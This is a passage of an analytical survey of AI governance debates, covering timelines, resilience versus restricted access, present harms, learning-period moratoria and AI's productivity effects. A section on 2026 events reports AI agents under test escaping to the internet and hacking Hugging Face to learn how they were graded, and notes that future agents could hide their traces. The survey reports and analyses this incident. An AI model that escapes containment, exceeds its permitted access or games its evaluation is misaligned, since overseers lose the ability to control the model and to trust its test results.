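Their answer to a well-known thought experiment shows what this relies on. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. They reply that no organisation would give such a system important decisions before it had handled smaller ones well. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible shoplifted even once, the organisation would stop using it. A system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass those early trials, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem on which developers have an advantage, because they can examine the system's internals. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, as further measurements did for an asteroid once estimated to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032.

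The reply works only if organisations demand proof before they extend a system's access. In 2025, that was mostly a prediction about how companies would behave.

### Resilience or restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor want AI policy to aim mainly for resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, instead of what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They give the example of phishing, in which criminals use fake emails to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or theft, so making the model refuse would block honest users too. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training stop the attack wherever the email came from. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly place the defences where people try to buy the materials.

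They also have practical objections to nonproliferation. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. If only a few companies could build the best models, a flaw in one model would affect everything built on it, much as worms spread through the world's Windows computers in the 2000s.

| Their position in 2025 | Examples |
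|---|---|
| Support whatever AI turns out to be | technical experts in government; transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems; compulsory reporting of incidents; protection for whistleblowers; a strong free press |
| Support cautiously, because it could make a superintelligent system harder to control | releases of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them; several regulators instead of one |
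| Oppose | licences to build or distribute powerful AI; bans on open-weight models; limits on altering a model after release |

They also want governments to strengthen safety nets for people who lose work, consider taxing AI companies to fund the arts and journalism, and write rules that help useful products spread. An American law of 2000 did this for electronic signatures by making them valid.

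The middle row of the table is a problem for anyone who wants to govern AI without forecasting AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject policy based on the probability of AI catastrophe, because such probabilities are personal judgements with no record of similar events to support them. Yet open-weight releases are worth the risk only if a dangerous superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon. By recommending these releases, even cautiously, they implicitly make a rough estimate of that probability.

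The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but not of safety. He argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers don't foresee, which could justify stopping companies from selling some products. In their May 2026 reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company to use AI. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether society can build resilience and whether AI can help defenders more than attackers.

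They think it can. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained most because they had deeper access to their own systems. In the 1990s the American government tried to keep strong encryption from criminals by restricting exports and proposing a back door for itself. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They want strong justification for measures that restrict people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, that burden companies instead of the criminals, or that bypass normal lawmaking. The 2025 essay had listed export controls on chips under nonproliferation. They now call these controls modest, but poor at keeping dangerous abilities out of reach, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by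 months at most.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has not been a success so far. It requires many agencies to cooperate, legislatures to fund defences, and small hospitals and schools to get help they can't afford. They also admit that the American federal government isn't known for being good at such work. The government had not even passed the transparency rules that both camps support. Because their theory relies on ordinary institutions to cope with AI, they need to explain what would make those institutions start coping. They answer that the alternatives are worse, which may be true, but that doesn't protect hospitals from cyber attacks in the near term.

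### Accountability for present harms

AlgorithmWatch objects to making AGI central to AI governance. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but think that forecasts of superintelligence distort governance. They argue that writers who treat AGI as inevitable ask only how to align it, and no longer ask which AI systems people want or who should build them. As an example, they quote a line from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that it is tempting to align superintelligence and let it solve everything else. This is a little unfair, because most of that paper explains why the plan would not be enough. They more fairly point out that the paper's list of challenges leaves out environmental damage.

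Loi and colleagues also object to multiplying the probability of extinction by the size of the loss, which lets even an improbable extinction outweigh any harm to people alive now. The probability comes from expert opinion, and the method ignores the idea that some treatment of people is wrong however large the benefits elsewhere. They add that the calculation favours dangers that are easy to model. Violations of human rights could erode democracy, and a broken democracy might fail to deal with an existential threat, but few people who worry about extinction study that path. It closely resembles the existential risk factors that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, and Loi and colleagues admit that it too needs empirical research.

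They also think a focus on extinction suits AI companies, which can pay for research on superintelligence and look responsible without changing the products they sell. AlgorithmWatch itself develops methods for assessing how such products affect fundamental rights, and it investigates algorithmic discrimination, the spread of data centres and the conditions of the workers who train AI. During elections in Germany and Switzerland, it found that chatbots' safeguards against misinformation often failed to recognise regional candidates. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, also emphasises present harms and concentrates on the market power of the largest technology companies.

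Narayanan and Kapoor share much of this. They too distrust estimates of the probability of doom, and they write that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the press and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophe. But they worry about too much caution as well as too little. They think it may be a mistake to label a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", because the same office might use AI both to refuse claims and to read scanned forms. They also appeal to the freedom of people who want to build and use AI, whereas AlgorithmWatch is concerned with the rights of people subjected to it.

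Narayanan and Kapoor also have more faith in markets. They note that Waymo, the self-driving car company with the strongest reputation for care, did best, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and was closing. They admit that social media went differently. Companies neglected safety, regulators were slow, and researchers still argue about what harm the feeds do. It is harder to explain a teenager's depression, which may have many causes, than a car crash. AlgorithmWatch's approach therefore seems better suited to AI that screens job applicants or recommends posts, where the people harmed may never find out why, and Narayanan and Kapoor's to AI whose failures everyone can see.

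### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts

Critics of existential-risk arguments often say these arguments distract from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants worried more about bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction.

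Gilardi concluded, in a University of Zurich press release, that public debate shouldn't treat AI's present harms and its catastrophic risks as alternatives. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Hoes dismissed the catastrophic scenarios as "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had would have been against the people her result helped.

The experiments are good evidence of how the public responds to a few headlines, but they can't show what happens in a parliament. A survey respondent can say they are very worried about everything, while a committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. To answer the question for lawmakers, researchers would have to compare bills, hearings and budgets over the years in which existential risk became prominent. Loi and colleagues come closer to this by reporting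 that the foundation Open Philanthropy put $336 million into AI safety research. The foundation also placed a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. This is evidence of funding and access, but the paper doesn't identify a law on present harms that failed because of them.

Catastrophe can also draw attention to ordinary regulation. In September 2026, The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* cited that summer's incidents with AI agents in calling for aggressive regulation of AI companies. But messages about present harms may win more public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They say that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public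 pressure. Talking about jobs might therefore help even campaigners who care only about preventing extinction.

### Common ground with AI 2027

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement listing eleven points on which Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-writers. All five expected AI to remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. They thought AI might soon match experts on nearly every existing benchmark, yet none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also agreed that the world would not be normal at all if strong AGI came into use within a decade.

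The *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, because they thought strong AGI would have to learn from long use in the real world. Despite this disagreement, both groups wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, technical experts in government and no autonomous AI control of critical systems. They also agreed that governments should watch for companies automating AI research in secret.

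This is probably the best evidence that some governance makes sense whenever AGI arrives, since its signatories disagree by decades about when that will be. Most of what they agreed on would help governments find out what is happening. They did not agree on limiting what companies may build or release, and the date of AGI matters most for those limits.

### Their claims after the events of 2026

The joint statement also said that AI before strong AGI would not operate autonomously for long periods, but six months later that looked doubtful. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from one prompt for about $917. They criticised the claim because the prompt was thousands of lines long, Google released neither the code nor the logs, and nobody had checked whether the agents copied existing software. But they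 accepted that the case added to growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to what could go wrong during development and testing. They also wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

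The most damaging of these admissions is that they trusted companies too much. Their answer to the paperclip story assumed that organisations would give access only to systems that had proved trustworthy. Yet they write that OpenAI failed to use known methods that would have prevented the attack, which happened during testing, when they had expected firms to catch bad behaviour safely. Their claim that people can control capable systems may still hold, since those methods existed, but the claim that commercial incentives will make companies use them looks much weaker.

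Their view of hacking has changed too. In 2025 they wrote that tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. In 2026 they thought AI agents could plausibly upset that balance, and they called for urgent action while saying nobody could yet be certain.

They count their prediction that dangerous behaviour would appear gradually as a success, because the agents' misconduct came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This gives the prediction some support, but agents that hid their traces well would not have come to light, so the known cases were always likely to involve clumsy ones. But Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the outside investigation, doubted that there would be another warning as clear, because future groups of agents could cover their tracks better, according to remarks quoted in The Nation.

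Of the predictions in *AI as Normal Technology*, slow economic change has held up best. Thompson, who disagreed with the paper about safety, agreed in May 2026 that growth and unemployment looked ordinary. It is too early to call the prediction confirmed, because it covers decades and is less than two years old. *AI 2027* also predicted gradual diffusion before strong AGI, so ordinary growth figures in 2026 don't favour either view. *AI as Normal Technology* also predicted that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. This is harder to judge, because an experiment in which a chatbot changes somebody's opinion, or gets them to give a little to charity, doesn't test it.

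By September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and wanted standards for how those companies organise and supervise their work. This position is closer to AlgorithmWatch's demand for corporate accountability, though a hacking incident led them to it, not a concern for human rights. They had noted in 2025 that liability is limited because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. If a company's agents ran on nearly every consumer device and destroyed people's data, its bankruptcy would do little to compensate them.

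## The case that a later arrival lowers the urgency, and the replies

If AGI is still decades away, governments would seem to have time to spare. How much time depends on what counts as late, and that has changed. In her newsletter *Rising Tide*, Helen Toner (2025) described the debate before ChatGPT. People with "short" timelines thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. They argued that safety research, international agreements and better security at AI companies could take that long too, so the work should start at once. Their opponents saw no sign of such AI in the next 30 years and thought it made more sense to deal with bias and surveillance. Toner mentions a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to justify the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

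Toner observed that by 2025, many people known for their long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, a forecast that had been considered alarming a few years earlier. A sceptic who expects AGI in 2040 therefore has the same timeline that others once gave as a reason to start preparing immediately. Those others may have been wrong, but the sceptic can no longer rebut their argument by calling the timeline "long". Toner's observation applies mainly to people who follow AI closely, and many other people still don't expect human-level AI in their lifetimes.

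### Waiting for evidence

Adam Thierer (2025) made a detailed case for waiting in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, written to a working group of the US House of Representatives. The R Street Institute is an American think tank that promotes free markets and limited government. Thierer wanted Congress to set a "learning period", a limited time in which neither the federal government nor the states could pass certain new rules aimed at AI.

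His model was the early internet of the 1990s, when Congress and the Clinton administration chose not to solve every hypothetical problem before companies could go online. By 2022 the digital economy made up 10% of American GDP, and American firms led the world in almost every part of it. He feared that AI would get the opposite treatment. In the first three months of 2025, American lawmakers introduced more than 900 bills related to AI, compared with 743 in all of 2024. The state bills defined terms such as "high-risk" inconsistently, and many didn't agree on what artificial intelligence was. A large company can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a startup may have to give up on some states or products.

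A learning period would give small firms time to grow and lawmakers time to find out which problems are real. Thierer thinks consumer protection law, civil rights law, product recalls and ordinary lawsuits would still apply to AI in the meantime. When he repeated the argument to a House subcommittee, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute gave the opposing view, saying the industry "has fooled us once", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

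Colorado's experience gives Thierer some support. The R Street Institute's *Colorado's AI law sparks regret* describes how the state's legislators rushed through a broad AI law in May 2024 and were soon trying urgently to fix it. In May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, the state replaced it with a lighter one that mostly requires disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The early law was badly made but easy to undo, though it might have been harder to undo after companies had spent years complying with it.

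Others have made milder or more specific arguments for waiting. The Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026) praised President Trump for refusing to sign an executive order on frontier AI, arguing that a federal checkpoint would teach innovators to wait for permission. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, preferred "iterative" governance to policy driven by fears of doom or hopes of endless prosperity. An essay in Lawfare warned against premature rules and cited Dario Amodei's complaint that people had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Amodei's forecast for AGI is one of the earliest, so people can prefer to wait for evidence without believing that AGI is far away.

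A late date does reduce the harm of waiting. If AGI is 25 years off, governments could spend five years learning and still have 20 to write better rules. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock think that the case for leaving AI to the market usually depends, at least tacitly, on doubts about how capable AI will become. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), they agree with Thierer that governments have a poor record of regulating technologies they don't yet understand. One of their examples is a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. But they point out that hardly anyone wants to leave nuclear weapons to the market. If AI's military importance becomes at all comparable, governments will regulate it at some point, and unprepared ones will probably do it badly.

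The difficulty is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British academic who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is new, people could easily change how it develops, but they don't know its effects well enough to say what needs changing. By the time they know, firms have built their businesses around it, the public depends on it, and change has become slow and expensive.

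Thierer's learning period would give legislators time to understand AI, but it would also give the technology time to become entrenched. While legislators learned, hospitals, banks and schools would go on buying AI systems and reorganising their work around them. His own precedents give reason for caution. Congress limited taxes on internet access and electronic commerce in 1998 and made the limits permanent in 2016. It restricted regulation of commercial human spaceflight in 2004, and that restriction runs until 2028. Both may have been good policies, but an industry that grows up under a moratorium has good reason to lobby for an extension, so a pause on rules can become as hard to reverse as the rules themselves.

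MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a related problem, the "evidence dilemma", in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If people wait until they are certain that an intelligence explosion is coming, they will have no time to prepare for it. This problem is much less serious if AI improves slowly for 25 years, because there should then be many years of warning before AGI. Collingridge's dilemma would remain, because firms and governments would have ample time to become dependent on whatever they are using.

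Nobody knows that AI will improve slowly, though. Ord expects the uncertainty about dates to last until the events happen, when only the crudest responses will be possible. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also consider it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, but the mayor can't plan only for that outcome.

One compromise is to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger point for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise each step might look too small to justify a response. This is sensible, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma by itself. If the response involves an agency that takes four years to set up, somebody has to start before the trigger.

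Winter and Bullock's proposal fits this problem well. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend the time building governments' ability to regulate, by recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure ways to test models and share information, and drafting flexible legal powers. All of this takes years. Their proposal is close to Collingridge's own advice to stop relying on forecasts and prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

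Winter and Bullock's argument for the budget is weaker. They want governments to spend almost without limit on this preparation. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would repay its cost many times over. That reasoning would justify almost any expense, including others that compete for the same money. They also admit that most of the work would be redundant if AI progress stalled, although officials who can test a future model can presumably test the ones already on sale. Someone with Thierer's views might add that an agency with staff and powers will look for something to regulate.

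Even so, the two sides are fairly close on this point. The R Street Institute itself recommends a standing working group, led by two federal bodies that work on technical standards, to settle conflicts between federal and state AI policy. A government will learn very little during a learning period unless some of its officials are assigned to learn and can get the information they need.

### Concentrating on early AGI

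Someone who expects AGI to come late could still want nearly all the work to go into the case where it comes early, because the value of work depends on how much difference it makes as well as on how likely it is to be needed. If AGI arrives in 2028, the world will be at its least prepared, so a given improvement may prevent more harm. Few people work on the problem today, so each makes more difference than they would in a crowded field. They also know which companies, models and officials would be involved, so they can make concrete plans. Benjamin Todd's argument about the cost of training also supports focusing on the early case. If AI either reaches AGI by about 2030 or slows down, the years until then are unusually important.

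Work aimed at early AGI may also lose less of its value if the expected date turns out to be wrong. A method of testing models for dangerous abilities that is ready by 2028 should still have some use if AGI arrives in 2038, but a plan to train the leaders of 2038 would not help if AGI arrives in 2028.

Ord replied to this argument in *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, and he accepts much of it. He told Wiblin that work aimed at early arrival has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected. He also wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge by putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify.

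A hedge protects against one outcome while leaving room for the others. Ord suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk may have gone further and started to bet on early arrival, giving up the other outcomes, though he isn't sure because it is hard to know everything they are working on. So he thinks most governments should do more about the possibility that AGI comes soon, while the specialists should probably do more about the possibility that it doesn't.

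His main reason for planning for late arrival is that the world will have changed by then. If transformative AI came in 2028, the American president, the leading companies and the main technologies would probably be the same as in 2026. By 2035, the United States would have held at least two more presidential elections. A burst bubble might have ruined some of today's leading AI companies, unemployment might be above 10%, and voters might demand rules that no legislature would consider now. The technology could be different too, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote.

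American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could help if AGI comes in 2028 but make things worse if it comes in 2035. They may slow Chinese AI for a few years, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had 13 years to do so. Ord thinks the restrictions could well have backfired by then.

He therefore advises people to be more open to proposals that couldn't work today and less attached to ones that depend on today's circumstances. He also thinks they should compromise less to please whoever is in charge, and avoid claims that will discredit them if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030. This is a real danger for anyone known for predicting a particular year.

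This weakens the claim that work to prepare for early AGI would still help if AGI arrives later, but only for some of the work. A friendship with a senator's adviser may be useless by 2035. A good test for dangerous abilities might need rebuilding for new kinds of model, but people would at least know how to rebuild it.

Ord also thinks that specialists undervalue work that takes years to pay off, such as founding a research field, writing a book, completing a doctorate or rising through a government department. In 2009, he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. It had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. About ten years before the essay, Ord first met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called AI governance. Ord didn't know what Dafoe meant by it, but the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

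Ord's own successes show that a project can look too slow at the start and still finish in time, but not how often such projects work. The examples would be more convincing alongside some failures, since many organisations founded in 2009 have closed.

Some solutions may also need a long period of thought. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets, and each had to convince the other that it had done so. Eventually somebody suggested sawing the bombers in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Nobody could have planned when that idea would come, but it was more likely to occur to people who had spent years on the problem.

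### What a long project loses

A slow project loses some of its expected value because AGI might come first. A book, for example, takes roughly five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. Ord's forecast gives a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have had if AGI were certain to come later.

The same calculation works roughly for projects of other lengths. Ord's 80% interval starts three years away and his median is 2038, which implies a 10% chance of arrival within three years and a 50% chance within about 12. If the chance rises in a straight line from zero now to the first point, and then to the second, it is about 3% within one year and 41% within ten. A one-year project then has about a 97% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, and a ten-year project about 59%. The 59% is rough, but any curve through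 Ord's numbers would put it between 50% and 80%.

Suppose several projects take the same effort and differ only in how long they take to produce results. On Ord's forecast, a five-year project has to be about 1.2 times as valuable as a one-year project to be the better choice, because 97 divided by 80 is about 1.2. A ten-year project has to be about 1.6 times as valuable.

There are two ways to give early arrival more weight. One is to think it more likely, as Kokotajlo does. On his forecast for AI as good as top human experts, the one-year project has roughly a 90% chance of finishing in time, and the two longer projects have roughly 45% and 27%. The other is to keep Ord's probabilities but count work as more valuable when it is ready for an early AGI. Under those probabilities, early arrival has a 20% chance. The one-year project is ready in time for about 17 of those 20 percentage points,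 and the longer projects for none. If readiness for early AGI counts three times as much, the one-year project scores 17 × 3 + 80 = 131, and the longer projects score 80 and 59.

| Assumption | Advantage a five-year project needs over a one-year project | Advantage a ten-year project needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's forecast | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Ord's forecast, early readiness counts three times | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
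| Kokotajlo's forecast | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| Ord's forecast, early readiness counts ten times | 3.1 times | 4.2 times |

Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. If so, many five-year projects would still be the best choice even on Kokotajlo's forecast, and a few ten-year projects would still be the best choice on the harshest assumption in the table. A project only slightly better than a quick alternative would no longer be the best choice. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they account for when AGI might arrive.

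The calculation leaves out how crowded the field will become. Ord expects more people to work on AI safety and governance later, which makes direct work more valuable now, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The calculation also gives no value to a project that finishes late, even though some projects do good before they are complete. For example, a researcher who spends ten years building up a field trains students and publishes findings throughout.

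### Leaving problems to later AI

Some problems might not need human work. If AI becomes far better than people at research, a philosopher who spends the 2020s on the rights of digital minds may produce less than an AI system could later produce in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in their paper against the general form of this objection, that people should work on alignment and leave everything else to an aligned superintelligence.

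A late date appears to strengthen the objection, since people would spend decades working on problems that AI would then solve quickly, but it also means going without AI's help for those decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several situations in which waiting for that help fails, and a later AGI makes some of them more serious and others less so.

Some challenges arrive before the AI that could deal with them. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country or an AI company. The group would then control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with the help of willing people who already have some. If AGI arrives late, AI could be useful for a coup for decades before it can help undo one.

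Early decisions can also set precedents. Governments are now working out what is acceptable for autonomous weapons, and their decisions may affect how many armed drones they build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement had survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and a new one that lasted as long would still matter if AGI came in the 2080s. But one durable treaty doesn't show that AI rules would last as long, and Colorado replaced its AI rules within two years.

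The case for acting now is stronger if AGI is near, because some preparations are slow. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and superintelligence might not speed them up much. People who will have to make enormous decisions need time to learn the background. Terms of office last for years, so many of the people who would be in charge in 2029 already hold power or are about to get it, but almost none of them will be in charge in 2050. A government that was sure AGI would arrive in 2050 could put off choosing and training the people who will handle it, though it might still want competent people in the meantime.

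The last situation involves agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will be ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising that whichever first builds superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything has the same expected share as if it were guaranteed a fifth. But a fifth of an enormously richer world would pay for most of what the country wants, and the other four fifths would add much less, so the guarantee is worth more to it. The country with the other 80% chance can reason the same way, but once either country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

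MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that a credible commitment by the winner to keep its promise would be very difficult. A later AGI would leave more time to design one, and probably more years in which neither country could be confident of winning. But the agreement would also have to survive several changes of government on each side. A reasonable approach would be to start the research early and not depend on a treaty until somebody has worked out how to enforce it.

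Work done now can also affect the help people eventually get from AI. Companies already write specifications for how their models should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI system should do if it is told to obey both the American Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. A good answer could influence what advice later systems give and which requests they refuse. Early work could also affect whether many people have access to the best AI or only a few company leaders do.

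They concede that some preparation can wait. They expect nanotechnology and technology for changing people's preferences to come late in an intelligence explosion, so they see limited value in preparing for either now, beyond having a few experts who understand them. The concession is small, because they list eight of their ten grand challenges as ones that could arise, or include opportunities that could close, before superintelligence can help. Their conditions are more useful for choosing between tasks within a challenge than between challenges. Space governance, for example, includes both agreements that countries may negotiate within a few years and the allocation of distant galaxies, which there is little need to settle soon.

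### Which actions depend on the date

The table sorts some of these actions by when they would be useful. Most would have a little value in other cases, so "only" is approximate.

| Pays off | Actions | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever AGI arrives | hiring technical experts into government; secure arrangements for testing models; enforcing existing law against harmful uses of AI | they help with systems already in use, and governments can adapt them as AI changes |
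| Only if AGI arrives early | emergency plans for today's leading companies; persuading the officials now in office; chip restrictions meant to preserve a lead of a few years | they depend on people, firms and advantages that may be gone by 2035 |
| Only if AGI arrives late | founding a research field; training students who will need ten years to become senior; developing policies that no legislature would pass today | they produce too little before about 2030 |

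For actions that depend on the date, it matters whether being wrong wastes effort or does harm. A doctoral student who planned for 2040 loses a few years of work if AGI comes in 2028, and officials who made emergency plans for 2028 lose some time if it comes in 2040. Governments can tolerate many mistakes of this kind, so they can reasonably prepare for both dates. Chip restrictions are riskier because, if AGI comes late, they may have helped create the rival industry they were meant to hold back. Anyone proposing them should therefore have to show that early arrival is likely enough to justify that risk, and should say when the restrictions would end if AGI doesn't arrive early.

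## Work, productivity and the distribution of gains

Andrew Knott thinks the consultancy where he works could automate 50 to 60% of the tasks and services it provides, using only the models of late 2025 and a year or two of integration work. He adds that similar automation in other industries would transform the economy without AGI. The estimate is one person's judgement about one small consultancy, and he doesn't say how he counted the tasks. Even if it is right, we can't tell from it how much more the firm would produce or how many people it would employ.

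Suppose a firm has 100 employees and AI takes over 55% of its listed tasks. Many of these are short jobs, such as formatting a report, so together they fill only 30% of working hours. Staff then spend a third of the time saved on briefing the AI and checking its work, which leaves a net saving of 20% of the firm's hours. The firm could do its existing work with 80 people, or keep all 100 and do 25% more. The choice depends mostly on how much work its clients want. If it cuts prices and they buy 25% more, nobody has to leave. If they buy 40% more, the firm has to hire another 12 people.

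The same 55% could therefore mean 20 fewer jobs, no change or 12 more. A government deciding whether AI calls for new economic policy should look at output, jobs and pay, but many of the best-known measurements are of tasks.

### From code written to software used

Software is the best place to compare tasks with output because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers in the later week would have been using AI privately.

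The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types; agents that write code alongside the programmer; and agents that work on assignments alone. Developers who had adopted all three recorded 180% more sets of code changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can install. Lines of code rose about 17-fold, though they are a poor measure of output.

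Even the 30% may overstate the benefit to users. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four marketplaces. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for some of the gains.

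Demirer and colleagues think people have become the bottleneck. Somebody still has to review the code, combine it with everyone else's and decide whether the product is ready. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25, which means that plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the two have equal weight (an assumption, to keep the sum simple), the standard formula for output Y from code C and human effort H is:

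Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (C) and human effort (H) both start at 1, output (Y) is also 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but even an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%, because human effort is then the only limit. Better coding tools would therefore soon stop helping much unless AI also took over the reviewing.

That has started to happen at one company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software firm told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (bundles of code changes that a developer submits for approval). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

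The company reached its target in the tenth month, though the announcement itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing with practice, doubling after roughly nine months. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. Pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often than before, so any loss of quality isn't visible yet.

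Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues are confident that AI raised output but less sure by how much. The company also put no limit on how much AI its staff could use, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry. Pull requests are also an intermediate product. Among the GitHub developers, they rose 2.5-fold while releases rose 1.3-fold, so doubling its pull requests may not give a company much more to sell.

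### What the gains add up to

A simple formula connects savings on tasks to the productivity of a whole economy:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks that AI affects, by value × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In a 2024 working paper, later published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu popularised a way of estimating AI's effect on productivity, which is to multiply the share of tasks automated by the average cost saving on those tasks. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks by value and that firms would find it worth automating about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI cut the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Labour is a little over half the cost, so the total saving was about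 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade.

Those experiments used the chatbots of 2023, so the inputs need updating. The best American source on the share of firms using AI is a Census Bureau survey. Its first reading, reported in Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, was 3.7% in September 2023, and by the summer of 2026 the figure was about 22%. Some of that rise may come from new wording, because the bureau changed the question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes. Programmers are far ahead of this, with more than 70% of developers reporting daily AI use in a survey cited by He and colleagues.

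| | 2024 inputs | Cautious inputs for 2026 | High inputs for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
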